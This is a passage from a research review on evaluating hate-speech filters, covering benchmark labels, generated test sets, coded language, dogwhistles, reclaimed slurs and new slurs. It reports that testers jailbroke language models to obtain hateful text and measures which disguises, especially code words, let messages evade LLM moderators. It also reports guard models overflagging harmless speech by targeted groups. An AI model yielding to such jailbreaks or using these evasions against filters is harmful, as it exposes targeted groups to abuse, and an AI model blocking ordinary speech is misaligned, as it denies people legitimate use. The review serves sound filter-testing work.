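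Labels probably account for some of the gap as well. The merged collections used different definitions of harm, which Machlovi and colleagues reduced to "safe" and "unsafe". In one tweet labelled unsafe, the writer mentions only having eaten yellow snow as a child. Llama Guard, OpenAI's filter and SafePhi all classified it as safe, which was reasonable, but were marked wrong. On GPT-HateCheck, human readers agreed with about 93% of the labels they checked, so filters averaging 0.92 may be close to the highest score the labels allow, in which case the test can no longer separate good filters from excellent ones.

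One result suggests that GPT-HateCheck is unusually regular. SafePhi caught up with the other filters on it after further training on only a tenth of the set, roughly 470 messages. This shows that a filter needs little data to learn the pattern, though it doesn't prove that the other developers trained on similar text.

HateBench, released by Shen and colleagues in 2025, contains texts about 34 groups that were generated by six language models and labeled by people, so filters can be compared across models. When Becker and colleagues reran the tests, OpenAI's newer moderation filter had an F1 of 0.94 on GPT-3.5's texts, 0.66 on GPT-4's, and 0.52 on a separate corpus of human comments.

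Part of the difference in filters' F1 scores between the two generators comes from prevalence. About 72% of GPT-3.5's texts were hateful, compared with 30% of GPT-4's. A filter that catches 90% of hateful texts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones would have an F1 of 0.93 on the first mix and 0.84 on the second. A large drop remains after accounting for this, which suggests that GPT-4's hate was harder to recognise. All eight filters with results for both GPT-4's texts and the human comments did even worse on the human comments. Prevalence probably explains little of this further drop, since Machlovi and colleagues counted 26% of the same human corpus as unsafe.

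### When the generator refuses

Newer models increasingly refuse to write hateful text. Jin and colleagues had already found Llama 2 much more restrictive than GPT-3.5. *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 tended to avoid writing openly toxic text, or failed to write it, even with prompts designed to elicit it. Becker and colleagues measured the change by repeating HateBench's requests and adding three newer models. Each model received 1,836 prompts, two-thirds of them with a jailbreak.

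| Generator | Hateful texts in HateBench | Hateful texts in the 2026 rerun |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | 312 | 0 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 |
| Dolly 2 | 551 | 857 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 |
| Mistral 7B | not included | 1,253 |
| GPT-5-nano | not included | 0 |
| GPT-OSS | not included | 0 |

The counts for the two years are not perfectly comparable, because people labelled the first set and a model labelled the second. Still, it is clear enough that GPT-4 produced no hateful texts, and all those in the new set came from older models or models with weaker safeguards. A test built this way shows how filters handle those models' writing, which may differ from the hateful text people produce with other tools today.

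The jailbreaks introduced another distortion. They produced 4,320 of the 5,054 hateful texts, while most of the harmless texts came from plain requests. Becker and colleagues noticed that jailbroken models often swore even when their answers were not hateful. Crude language therefore appeared mostly in texts labelled hateful, so a filter that reacts mainly to swearing could get a score that overstates its ability to detect hate.

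Language models don't always refuse to write harmful text. Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft obtained 60,000 hateful texts from GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, so the exact version, prompt and form of access evidently matter. Testers can also use "uncensored" models, as Bassani and Sanchez did to get harmful answers, or train their own generator. *ToxiGAN* trains a generator of toxic text and uses a large language model only to supply neutral text as a reference. In many of its experiments, adding the generated texts to a small training set helped a classifier as much as adding real labelled data, or more. This is good evidence that generated texts are useful for training, but it doesn't show that they work well as test cases.

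A model asked for hateful text may partially refuse by writing something mild, which is harder to notice than a flat refusal. If test cases are labeled according to the request, the mild text is labeled hateful, and a filter that correctly passes it appears to have made an error.

### When generator, judge and filter are related

Becker and colleagues could not afford to have people label all their new texts, so they used GPT-5-mini. Its labels matched their own on 87.6% of a 900-text sample. Most disagreements over hate were false alarms, and human readers judged about a fifth of the texts that GPT-5-mini labelled hateful to be not hateful. If that rate holds for the whole set, about 1,100 of the 5,054 "hateful" texts are mislabelled. GPT-5-mini also disagreed with people on 36% of the texts generated by OPT but only 1% of those generated by GPT-3.5.

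The choice of judge may have changed which filter ranked first. On the original HateBench, which has human labels, TweetHate did best, with an F1 of 0.844 against 0.838 for OpenAI's newer filter. On the new set, OpenAI's filter led on every measure. Becker and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI made both the filter and the judge. The result isn't proof, because the texts had changed as well as the labels, but labels from Perspective can hide a similar filter's mistakes in the same way.

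If the model that generates the test cases is related to the filter, it can leave out the cases the filter would miss before a judge ever sees them, because a model that doesn't recognise a form of abuse is unlikely to write it on request. Using a judge model from a different developer helps, though models trained on much the same web text may still share weaknesses. Having people label a random sample of the test cases is a stronger check, provided the tester reports the results for that sample separately.

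### Repetition and old vocabulary

Language models also use a narrower range of insults than people do. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) compared human-labelled toxic text with text written by models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3. The human data contained 390 different insults, spread fairly evenly. Qwen3 used a single swear word more than 15,000 times, over twice the count of the most common term in the human data. When trained to remove toxicity from sentences, models that used the synthetic text did worse than one that used the human text. A test set with the same bias would repeatedly test a filter on a few common swear words and seldom on other insults.

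Larger sets only partly solve this. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that vocabulary grows much faster in human writing than in machine writing as more texts are added, and that variety of wording did not differ significantly between small and large models. Newer models may not help either. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared four ChatGPT models with 240 human writers and found that ChatGPT-4.5 used more varied vocabulary than the older models, yet its pattern of word use was less like a person's. Neither study was about abuse, and both predate the current models, but they suggest that asking for "diverse" texts will not by itself produce the variety of human writing.

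A model also can't supply a slur that entered use after its training unless someone gives it the word. HateCheck has the same limitation because its templates and slur list have not changed since 2020. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test how filters handle changes in language. A tester can add a new slur to templates within minutes, but only after someone has found it.

### Translated tests and local ones

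Machine translation is another cheap way to produce test cases. The SafetyPrompts review found that 113 of the 144 existing datasets it covered were in English only. The dataset covering the most languages, 106, was machine-translated from English, and the other 143 together covered only 31.

Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 studies that made test sets in several ways. Some researchers relied entirely on automatic translation, while others, including Bassani and Sanchez, had people check a small part of it. Others translated by hand or wrote local texts from scratch. Language coverage was uneven whatever the method. About 90% of the datasets included at least one of the world's best-resourced languages, but only 8% included any language with almost no digital presence.

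Translated sets suit comparisons between languages because they test the filter on the same requests in each one. If it catches a threat in English and misses the Italian version, the language is the likely cause. But a translation keeps the original label, as a paraphrase does. If a translator or program turns a slur into a mild word and nobody changes "hateful" to "harmless", a filter that correctly allows the text is marked wrong. A translated set also contains only the kinds of abuse that somebody thought of in the original language.

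Multilingual HateCheck avoids some of these faults. According to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), native-speaking experts wrote its 36,582 cases in ten languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) explains that the researchers dropped the tests of reclaimed slurs and of harmless uses of words that can also be slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalents. They also adapted the spelling tests to Arabic and Mandarin script. A program translating the English set would have kept these tests, but the translated sentences would no longer have tested anything.

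Even so, the researchers chose tests that broadly matched the English ones. Abuse found in only one country can be included only if it fits a category designed for English. To find out whether a filter misses such abuse, a tester needs texts from people who experience it.

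## What do keyword filters miss, and what do they wrongly block?

Keyword filters look for listed words, but the same word can be harmful in one text and harmless in another, so they block some harmless texts. They also miss abuse that contains no listed word. A longer list catches more abuse, but every ordinary word on it causes false alarms.

*Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) tested a list of 3,904 English terms from the online dictionary Wiktionary that are derogatory towards a group. A program searched tweets for these terms, including plurals and other inflected forms, and a language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged whether each match was offensive in context. On about 600 English tweets labelled by volunteers, this method had 94% precision but only 29% recall. The same model had 93% precision and 76% recall when it looked for hate without the list.

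The model may have caused some of the list's misses, since it could reject a match that people found hateful. Even so, most of the hateful tweets probably contained no listed term. The list was still useful alongside the model, as flagging every tweet that either method had flagged raised recall to 89%, with a precision of 92%.

### How do people disguise a word?

Coded language is wording that hides a meaning from filters or outsiders. Algospeak is coded language that writers want people to understand and moderation software to miss. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) sorted coded language into 11 mechanisms and 33 subtypes by how a reader recovers the hidden meaning. Two annotators then marked every coded expression in 1,400 English TikTok captions and 600 English Bluesky posts.

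The researchers asked three language models which posts contained coded language. The table shows GPT-5.4's recall for seven of the mechanisms, with and without a description of the taxonomy in the model's instructions.

| Mechanism | Example | Posts | Recall without taxonomy | Recall with taxonomy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Altered spelling | "w33d" for weed | 151 | 80% | 94% |
| Sound-alikes | "not see" for Nazi | 331 | 65% | 76% |
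| Shortened forms | "DV" for domestic violence | 240 | 59% | 72% |
| Ciphers and number codes | "1312" for ACAB, an anti-police slogan | 63 | 59% | 95% |
| Emoji and symbols | A juice emoji for "Jews" | 72 | 83% | 93% |
| Substitute words and numbers | "accountant" for sex worker | 128 | 56% | 71% |
| Euphemism and vague wording | "spicy content" for pornography | 135 | 65% | 76% |

The more ordinary one of these disguises is, the more harmless text a keyword filter must block to catch it. Few harmless texts contain "w33d", and a program can undo many altered spellings by turning "3" back into "e" before it checks the list. But blocking "not see" would also block "I did not see your message", and most people who use a juice emoji or mention an accountant mean it literally.

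Writers also combined mechanisms in 257 of the 1,737 coded expressions (14.8%). For example, they turn "Anti-Fascist Action" into "161" by shortening it to AFA and replacing each letter with its position in the alphabet. A filter that can undo only one of these steps will miss the meaning.

Overall, GPT-5.4 found 60% of the coded posts without the taxonomy and 77% with it, while precision fell from 88% to 86%. The gains for individual mechanisms are less certain, because the instructions and the categories came from the same taxonomy. Many posts also contained several coded expressions, so GPT-5.4 could be counted as detecting a sound-alike when it had detected only an emoji.

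Two simpler classifiers, trained on labelled posts, did worse. They were right about 68% of the time, compared with 55% for answering "not coded" every time. The researchers split the data so that posts found through the same search term never appeared in both the training and test sets, which meant the classifiers could not succeed just by memorising those terms.

Annotators found coded language in 44.8% of the posts, but this doesn't measure how common it is on either platform, because the researchers picked only some of the posts at random and found the others by searching for terms associated with coded language. Coded posts also aren't necessarily harmful. People write this way to discuss sex, illness or abuse on platforms that might otherwise hide what they say, and a filter that blocked all coded language would block those discussions too.

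### How many words must a writer change?

In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (May 2026), Fillies, Robertson and Hancock measured how heavily a message must be disguised to get past a language model. They wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long, and checked that GPT-4o classified all of them as misinformation. GPT-4o also identified the six words in each sentence that most influenced its classification.

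A researcher then disguised these words, starting with the most influential. The five levels of disguise covered from about 10% to about 50% of the sentence, each changing roughly one more word than the last. With seven strategies, this made 20 × 7 × 5 = 700 items.

Seven language models took two tests. In the detection test, they judged three times whether each item contained misinformation, and the majority verdict counted. In the understanding test, they tried to reconstruct the original words, and a reconstruction counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar. The researchers fitted S-shaped curves to the results to estimate where each success rate fell to one half. For GPT-4o-mini, the estimates were:

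| Strategy | Changed words before half the items escaped detection | Changed words before reconstruction fell to half |
|---|---:|---:|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Respelling as another word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Sound-alike spellings | More than 5 | Not reached |
| Misspellings | Not reached | Not reached |

Code words, which are ordinary words given a new meaning, were the most effective disguise. With four of them, 80% of the items escaped detection. Misspellings were the least effective, and GPT-4o-mini still caught more than 80% of the misspelled items at the highest level. An exact-match keyword filter, however, misses a word if one letter is changed, so a test made mostly of misspellings will exaggerate a language model's advantage over a keyword filter.

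Code words were the quickest way to get past all seven models, whichever estimate is used for GPT-4o-mini. The paper's main results give 2.7 code words for that model, while its appendix gives 3.7. Estimates for the other six ranged from about 1.7 to 2.7 words.

#### Hiding a message without losing the reader

Writers of algospeak want to reach people, so a disguise that nobody understands is useless to them. Fillies and colleagues express their aim as choosing the amount of disguise, *d*, that maximises:

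share of readers who understand at *d* × share of messages that escape detection at *d*

The filter catches nearly every undisguised message, but too much disguise makes a message that escapes the filter hard for readers to understand. In this experiment, code words made messages unintelligible well before they became good at hiding them. With one code word, GPT-4o-mini reconstructed the original only 40% of the time, and the fitted curve suggests that about 7% of the items escaped detection. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of roughly 3% for messages that both escape the filter and are understood.

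A community that already knows the code would understand far more, and the filter might still miss it. Code words are therefore more dangerous in such a community than the 3% suggests. The paraphrase results probably also understate how much readers understood, since readers can follow a paraphrase perfectly without being able to guess the words it replaced.

The experiment also had no human readers, so "understanding" means only that a model could recover the words. The 20 sentences cover one subject in one language, and a researcher wrote the disguises instead of collecting them from real users. Spotting misinformation also requires knowing the facts, unlike spotting a slur. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are older than today's best, so the thresholds may have changed. The difference between code words and misspellings is more likely to last, because a misspelled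 word still resembles the original.

### Dogwhistles and hate with no marked word

A dogwhistle is a phrase that sounds innocent to most people but has a second meaning for insiders. "Cosmopolitan", for example, usually means worldly, but some antisemites use it to mean Jewish. If challenged, speakers can say they meant only the ordinary sense.

In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) collected 340 English dogwhistles from research papers, news coverage, blogs and community wikis. They then filled 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck with group names, slurs or dogwhistles. Perspective gave the sentences with dogwhistles the lowest toxicity scores on average. Some of those low scores may be reasonable, because a sentence attacking "cosmopolitans" is ambiguous unless the reader knows who wrote it.

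The slurs also scored lower on average than the ordinary group names. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective may not have recognised some of the slurs as names for groups. Results varied widely from one slur to another, so testing a filter only on the best-known ones could miss this failure.

Language models are an unreliable source of dogwhistles. When Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 for examples, it produced 69% of the glossary's terms from formal politics but only 13% of those from the internet. Newer models would probably produce more of the terms, but they still depend on what is in their training data.

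Human collections also have gaps. Mendelsohn and colleagues were outsiders to almost all the groups that use these phrases, and insiders have little reason to explain them. The terms in their collection are mostly American.

*Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) started from the same glossary to build a dataset of posts containing dogwhistles, so groups with few entries in the glossary may also have few examples in the dataset. There is little other research to draw on, as *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) found only two earlier studies on detecting dogwhistles in English and three in Swedish.

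Adding the glossary to a keyword filter would block a lot of harmless text, because the glossary includes terms such as "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve", which people mostly use in their ordinary senses. Dogwhistle collections are better used to find candidate texts, which people then read in context.

Some hate has no special vocabulary. *Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies six common ways of implying hate in Chinese and English: irony, metaphor, puns, idioms, abbreviations and argot (the private language of a group). Irony is especially hard for a word list to catch. In Chinese online communities, for example, "little fairy" was once a compliment for a beautiful woman but is now a common misogynistic insult.

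Even trained classifiers rely heavily on keywords. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) trained three older classifiers on tweets. The best, BERT, caught 65 of the 119 hateful tweets that contained a listed keyword, but four of the 15 that did not. The other two classifiers caught one and two of those 15, though 15 tweets are too few for a reliable rate.

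### Why can't a word list find its own gaps?

Hate speech is rare in random posts, so researchers have often used word lists to find it. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) describes two well-known examples. Waseem and Hovy collected tweets containing any of 17 terms, and Davidson and colleagues searched for terms from Hatebase, a public list of hate vocabulary.

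Testing a keyword filter on a corpus collected with the same keywords is circular. If every hateful text in the corpus contains a listed word, a filter that blocks those words will have 100% recall. The corpus excludes hateful text without those words, so the score doesn't measure how much of it the filter would miss.

Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, checked three datasets against a list of 1,830 slurs and swear words. Their counts show how a filter that blocked every word on this list would perform:

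| Dataset | Abusive posts caught | Harmless posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Davidson | 1,408 of 1,430 (98%) | 3,992 of 4,163 (96%) |
| Founta | 2,673 of 4,965 (54%) | 5,517 of 67,881 (8%) |
| AbuseEval | 764 of 2,927 (26%) | 583 of 9,460 (6%) |

The same filter catches nearly all the abuse in one dataset and about a quarter in another. The keyword search also skewed the Davidson set's sample of harmless posts, almost all of which contain a listed word. These posts are useful for finding false alarms, but testing on them greatly exaggerates how often a filter would block ordinary posts.

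The Founta dataset combines keyword searches with random sampling, and researchers disagree about how many of its hateful posts contain no listed words. Yin and Zubiaga's figures imply about 86 hateful posts without a listed word for every 100 with one, while Rahman and colleagues counted about 10 in a nearly identical version of the data. Both teams took their words from the same two websites, so the difference may come from their matching rules. For example, a program that counts a short swear word inside a longer, innocent word will find many more matches.

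A narrow search can also fill a corpus with a few people's writing. Rahman and colleagues report that one user wrote 96% of the racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. The hateful examples in public datasets are also often profane. *Latent Hatred* (2021), which presents a dataset of implied hate, found a profanity concentration of about 20% or more in the hateful part of all but one of the public datasets it compared.

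Rahman and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by starting with a large random sample of tweets. They trained five kinds of classifier on five older datasets, kept every tweet that any of the models scored above a threshold, and drew 4,999 of these at random for people to label. About 14% were hateful. For every 100 hateful tweets that contained a listed word, there were roughly 15 that contained none.

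The method only partly avoids the limits of keyword filters, because its classifiers were trained on older datasets, including some gathered with keywords. The data would still lack any hate that none of the classifiers recognised. Annotator agreement on the labels was also low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.16, although kappa tends to be low when one label is much more common than the other.

### Harmless texts that contain the listed words

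#### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a targeted group sometimes reclaim a slur, using it among themselves to express pride or friendship. In November 2026, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested how eight language models and Perspective handled this. The test used 300 posts containing slurs, 100 each against Black people, gay people and women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and the majority considered the slur reclaimed in about 59% of them.

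None of the systems agreed reliably with the communities. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. The guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and almost every derogatory one, so on these posts it did little more than a keyword filter would.

This was partly because WildGuard's developers built it to check conversations with chatbots, not social media posts, and Chance and Chang treated its "harmful request" verdict as a judgement that the slur was derogatory. But a user can paste such a post into a chatbot, perhaps to translate it, and a filter that reacts to the slur alone would block that request.

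Agreement was lowest for the slur against Black people and highest for the one against women. The guard models are therefore most likely to misclassify the speech of Black users, one of the groups that hate filters are meant to protect.

Explaining the difference between reclaimed and derogatory use helped some models and hurt others. The guard model ShieldGemma improved most: its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. This was largely because it became more lenient, with its average violation score falling by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It may therefore also miss more real abuse.

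The community labels are limited too, because nobody knew who had written most of the posts and annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the group. Nearly half of the posts (141) came from the hate-speech project with 20 adversarial testers, some of whom may have been outsiders imitating a community's speech.

#### Names of groups

Filters can also flag text because it names a group. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited three guard models and four filters that developers use to clean training data. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38% of web sentences mentioning transgender people and 22% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender). It flagged 30% of sentences mentioning women and 19% of those mentioning men. The other two guard models showed similar gaps.

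These rates come from sentences that at least one of the training-data filters had already flagged, so they do not measure how often the models block ordinary text. The sentences about different groups also differed in other ways. Llama Guard flagged 96% of those mentioning Central Americans, but a list of sexual words flagged 99% of the same sentences, so the high rate may be due mainly to sexual content rather than bias against the group.

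The guard models' verdicts often matched that word list's, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.50 for two of the three models and 0.25 for Llama Guard. Replacing a keyword filter with a guard model may therefore leave some of the same mistakes.

Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide which to remove from training data. The students would have kept 91% of what the guard models flagged, including medical information and personal accounts of discrimination. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure doesn't measure the models' precision. The students might also have kept sentences for training that they would not want a chatbot to write.

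#### Quotation and counterspeech

People who object to abuse often quote it, and keyword filters can wrongly block them. A victim may repeat an insult in a complaint, and a teacher may ask a chatbot to explain why a slur is offensive. Labellers can make the same mistake. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) found that labellers of a keyword-gathered corpus had marked tweets that quoted hate as hateful, even if the person quoting it was objecting. About 30% of the tweets labelled hateful contained the retweet marker.

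One invented pair shows why a test needs harmless texts with the same words:

- **Harmful:** "Immigrants are vermin."
- **Harmless:** "My boss said immigrants are vermin, and I want to report him."

A keyword filter with "vermin" on its list flags both sentences. On a test of 100 sentences like the first, it would have perfect recall and look excellent. If the test also included 100 like the second, recall would still be 100%, but the false positive rate would be 100% and precision would be 50%. Testers can also give credit only when a filter classifies both sentences in a pair correctly. This filter would then score zero, as would one that passed everything.

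### Which sources supply which evasions?

Altered spellings are the easiest disguise to produce, because adversarial testers can readily write them and a program can generate thousands by applying substitution rules to known slurs. Testers and programs can also produce emoji and sound-alikes, but someone must first tell the program what each new one stands for. Logs and user reports are useful for finding out which of these disguises people really use.

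Real-traffic logs and user reports are better sources for substitute words, because the meaning of these words depends on a community's habits. Once a substitute word is known, red-teamers can generate synthetic examples that use it in many different sentences.

None of the four sources supplies dogwhistles reliably. The main collections come from journalists, researchers and community wikis. Human-verified reports could add to these collections if the reviewers included members of the targeted groups. Logs can provide examples of the same phrases used in their ordinary senses.

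Adversarial testers are the strongest source of hateful text that contains no flagged keywords. Language models can also write it, if people check the results, and random samples from logs contain a little.

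## How can a test keep up with new slurs?

Hostile vocabulary changes in at least three ways, and each makes a test go out of date differently.

A keyword filter misses a newly coined slur until someone adds it to the list. Adding it causes few false positives, because hardly any harmless text contains it.

People also give existing words a hostile meaning. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult in Britain. The word still means ham, so a filter that blocks it also blocks recipes. A fair test needs sentences that use the word in each sense.

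A word can also become more or less offensive while still referring to the same people. For example, some terms for Asian communities became more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic, and targeted groups sometimes reclaim slurs. As a result, a test set can contain realistic texts with outdated labels.

### Twenty models on six years of posts

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on changing language, including GPT-4o, Perspective, OpenAI's moderation filter and several small open models. Their first experiment used 3,000 English Reddit posts from a Singapore dataset, dated 2017 to 2022, and scored each year separately. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 on hateful posts fell every year:

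| GPT-4o's F1 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Harmless posts | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Most of the other models also got worse on hateful posts and better on harmless ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that the models rely too much on older associations, such as the link between "gammon" and ham, and miss newer ones.

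The mix of posts changed too, however, and F1 depends on prevalence. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, scored zero on hateful posts in every year, almost certainly because it called everything harmless. For a model like that, F1 on harmless posts depends only on *h*, the share of posts that are harmless:

F1 = 2*h* ÷ (1 + *h*), so *h* = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

The model's F1 on harmless posts rose from 0.671 in 2017 to 0.828 in 2022, which implies that hateful posts fell from about half of the sample to about 29%.

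Given those shares, GPT-4o's two F1 scores imply that it caught about 80% of hateful posts in both 2017 and 2022, while its false positive rate rose from 30% to about 36%. If neither rate had changed, its F1 on hateful posts would still have dropped from 0.76 to about 0.64, so most of the decline came from hate becoming rarer in the sample. The scores are also consistent with a 2017 sample of only about 120 posts, too few to be sure that the false positive rate rose at all.

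The experiment couldn't show much about words coined after training, because every model with a known cutoff had training data from 2021 or later. There is better evidence that classifiers become outdated. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Florio and colleagues in which macro F1 dropped by more than 10 to 15% on texts written long before or after the training data.

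One comparison in *Hatevolution* doesn't depend on the changing mix, because it tests different classifiers on the same posts. Di Bonaventura and colleagues used the four classifiers from the hate-speech project that had 20 adversarial testers. Three more rounds of attacks after the first raised the score on HateCheck, a fixed test, from 0.62 to 0.95. They didn't improve the average on the dated posts, which was 0.60 for the round 1 classifier and 0.55, 0.56 and 0.59 for those from rounds 2, 3 and 4.

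### Swapping in a new word

For the second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 pairs of Reddit sentences from an existing dataset, NEO-BENCH. In each pair, a new word or phrase collected between 2020 and 2023 replaces an ordinary one without changing the meaning. Three of the researchers labelled the sentences as hateful or harmless. They then measured how often the replacement changed a model's verdict:

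label-flip rate = pairs with two different verdicts ÷ all pairs

Here is an invented pair:

- "My brother spent all night reading bad news."
- "My brother spent all night doomscrolling."

If a filter passes the first sentence and flags the second, the pair counts as a flip. Both sentences mean the same thing, so one of the results must be wrong. If the filter flags both, it makes two mistakes, but the pair doesn't count as a flip. GPT-4o flipped on 32 of 341 pairs, or 9.4%. Six of the 20 models flipped on more than 10% of pairs, and the worst flipped on 16%. Perspective flipped on only 2.9% and also had the highest macro F1, at 0.71.

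A low flip rate isn't always a good sign. OpenAI's moderation filter never flipped because it gave every sentence the same label. Its macro F1 of 0.48 is what a filter would get by labelling every sentence harmless if about 6% were hateful. The experiment therefore mostly measures how filters react to new words in harmless sentences, with too little hate to show whether they recognise new slurs. This is understandable because the pairs came from earlier work on English neologisms, which *KoNeoBench* (2026), a test of new Korean words, describes as testing skills such as translation and writing definitions.

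### Do fixed tests predict results on changing language?

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also ranked the 20 models on four fixed hate-speech tests and compared these rankings with those from the two experiments. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

Seven of the eight reported correlations are negative, between −0.07 and −0.31, and the other is 0.19. Every 90% confidence interval includes zero. For HateCheck and the dated posts, for example, the correlation is −0.27, with an interval of −0.59 to 0.13. Taken at face value, these figures show no reliable agreement between fixed tests and changing language, but they don't establish that models with good scores on fixed tests do worse on newer language.

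The correlations do not match the scores printed in the same paper, though. The standard formula for *n* models without ties is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n*³ − *n*)

The models' printed scores on HateCheck and on the dated posts have a rank correlation of 0.70 (1 − 6 × 396 ÷ 7,980, where 396 is the sum of the squared rank differences). The other seven comparisons give correlations between 0.57 and 0.75, so the fixed tests and the dated posts put the models in a broadly similar order.

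Much of this agreement comes from a few small models that did badly on everything. A fixed test can still give a very misleading result for a particular filter. The classifiers from rounds 2, 3 and 4 of the adversarial project took the top three places on HateCheck but came ninth, tenth and eleventh on the dated posts.

### How do newer models do?

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these experiments on the models released in 2026. The closest comparison is a study of Chinese terms, *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 974 terms that look harmless but have acquired a harmful use, such as "Android" for a person of low status. The study used a language model, Qwen3-Max, to write a sentence for each term, with instructions to make that term the only harmful word. The test set has 490 of these sentences and 134 harmless ones that also contain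 new terms.

The researchers asked an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, to explain each term, and people judged whether it knew the new meaning. The table shows the share of harmful sentences that several systems caught:

| System | All terms | Terms Qwen2.5-7B knew | Terms it did not know |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perspective | 5.9% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Alibaba's filter for user content | 26.3% | 29.1% | 23.3% |
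| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 56.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% | 71.3% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.8% | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.8% | 92.1% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to search the web | 92.9% | 91.7% | 94.1% |

The newer general-purpose models did far better than GPT-4o without flagging everything. Judging by its overall accuracy, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged only about four of the 134 harmless sentences. The guard model Llama Guard 3 classified 25% of all the sentences correctly, barely more than the 21% it would have scored by passing every one.

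Qwen3-Max's result may be too favourable, because the model also helped decide which terms were harmful. A model that scores highly on this test recognises these 974 terms but could still miss terms that appear later.

#### Words a model cannot know

Qwen2.5-7B's training data ended in October 2023. In February 2024, a Chinese television gala gave rise to the phrase "spring mountain philosophy", which mocks people who scheme for themselves at the group's expense. When Cui and colleagues tested the model on a sentence containing the phrase, it made up a meaning and misjudged the sentence.

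A model that writes test cases has the same limit. Someone has to give it the new term, its meaning and preferably a few real examples, or the model has to find them online.

Cui and colleagues tried the second option by training Qwen2.5-7B to look up unfamiliar terms, which raised its detection rate from 62% to 93%. A version trained on the same material without web search reached 88%, so most of the improvement came from practice on similar sentences. Searching helped most with terms the original model had not known, raising detection from 85% to 94%.

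A web search can find a slur's meaning only if someone has already explained it in public. Cui and colleagues counted a term as toxic only if the harmful meaning appeared on the first page of Google results. Their test therefore leaves out slurs that only a small community understands, which are probably the hardest for a filter to catch.

To check whether a filter misses newer slurs more often, a tester can record roughly when each term came into use. The tester can then report recall separately for terms older and newer than the filter's training cutoff. A single average would hide the difference, especially if most of the terms are old.

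### Finding new terms by comparing word use

When people replace a slur with another word, the new word tends to appear in the same kinds of sentences as the old one. Several methods look for this. Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. **Collect known terms.** The researchers merged six public lists and removed duplicates, words from other languages and words that are usually harmless. One list had included "India" as a slur. This left 749 terms.
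2. **Turn words into numbers.** A program gives every word in a collection of posts an embedding, which is a list of numbers based on the words that appear around it.
3. **Compare the numbers.** The program calculates the cosine similarity between each word and each known slur, and keeps words that score at least 0.75.
4. **Check the suggestions.** People read the suggested words and rejected 36% of them as harmless or irrelevant.
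5. **Update the filter.** The remaining words join the list, and the researchers retrain a classifier that uses it.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a known slur has the embedding (2, 1) and an unfamiliar word has (1, 2):

similarity = (2×1 + 1×2) ÷ (√5 × √5) = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

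This score is above 0.75, so the word goes to a reviewer. A word with the embedding (1, 3) would score 0.71, so no reviewer would see it.

The best version, which used the language model BERT to make the embeddings, expanded the list from 749 terms to 1,433. If reviewers rejected 36% of the suggestions in that version too, they read about 1,070 words to find the 684 new terms. That would take an afternoon, much less time than finding them by reading random posts.

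#### Did the longer list help?

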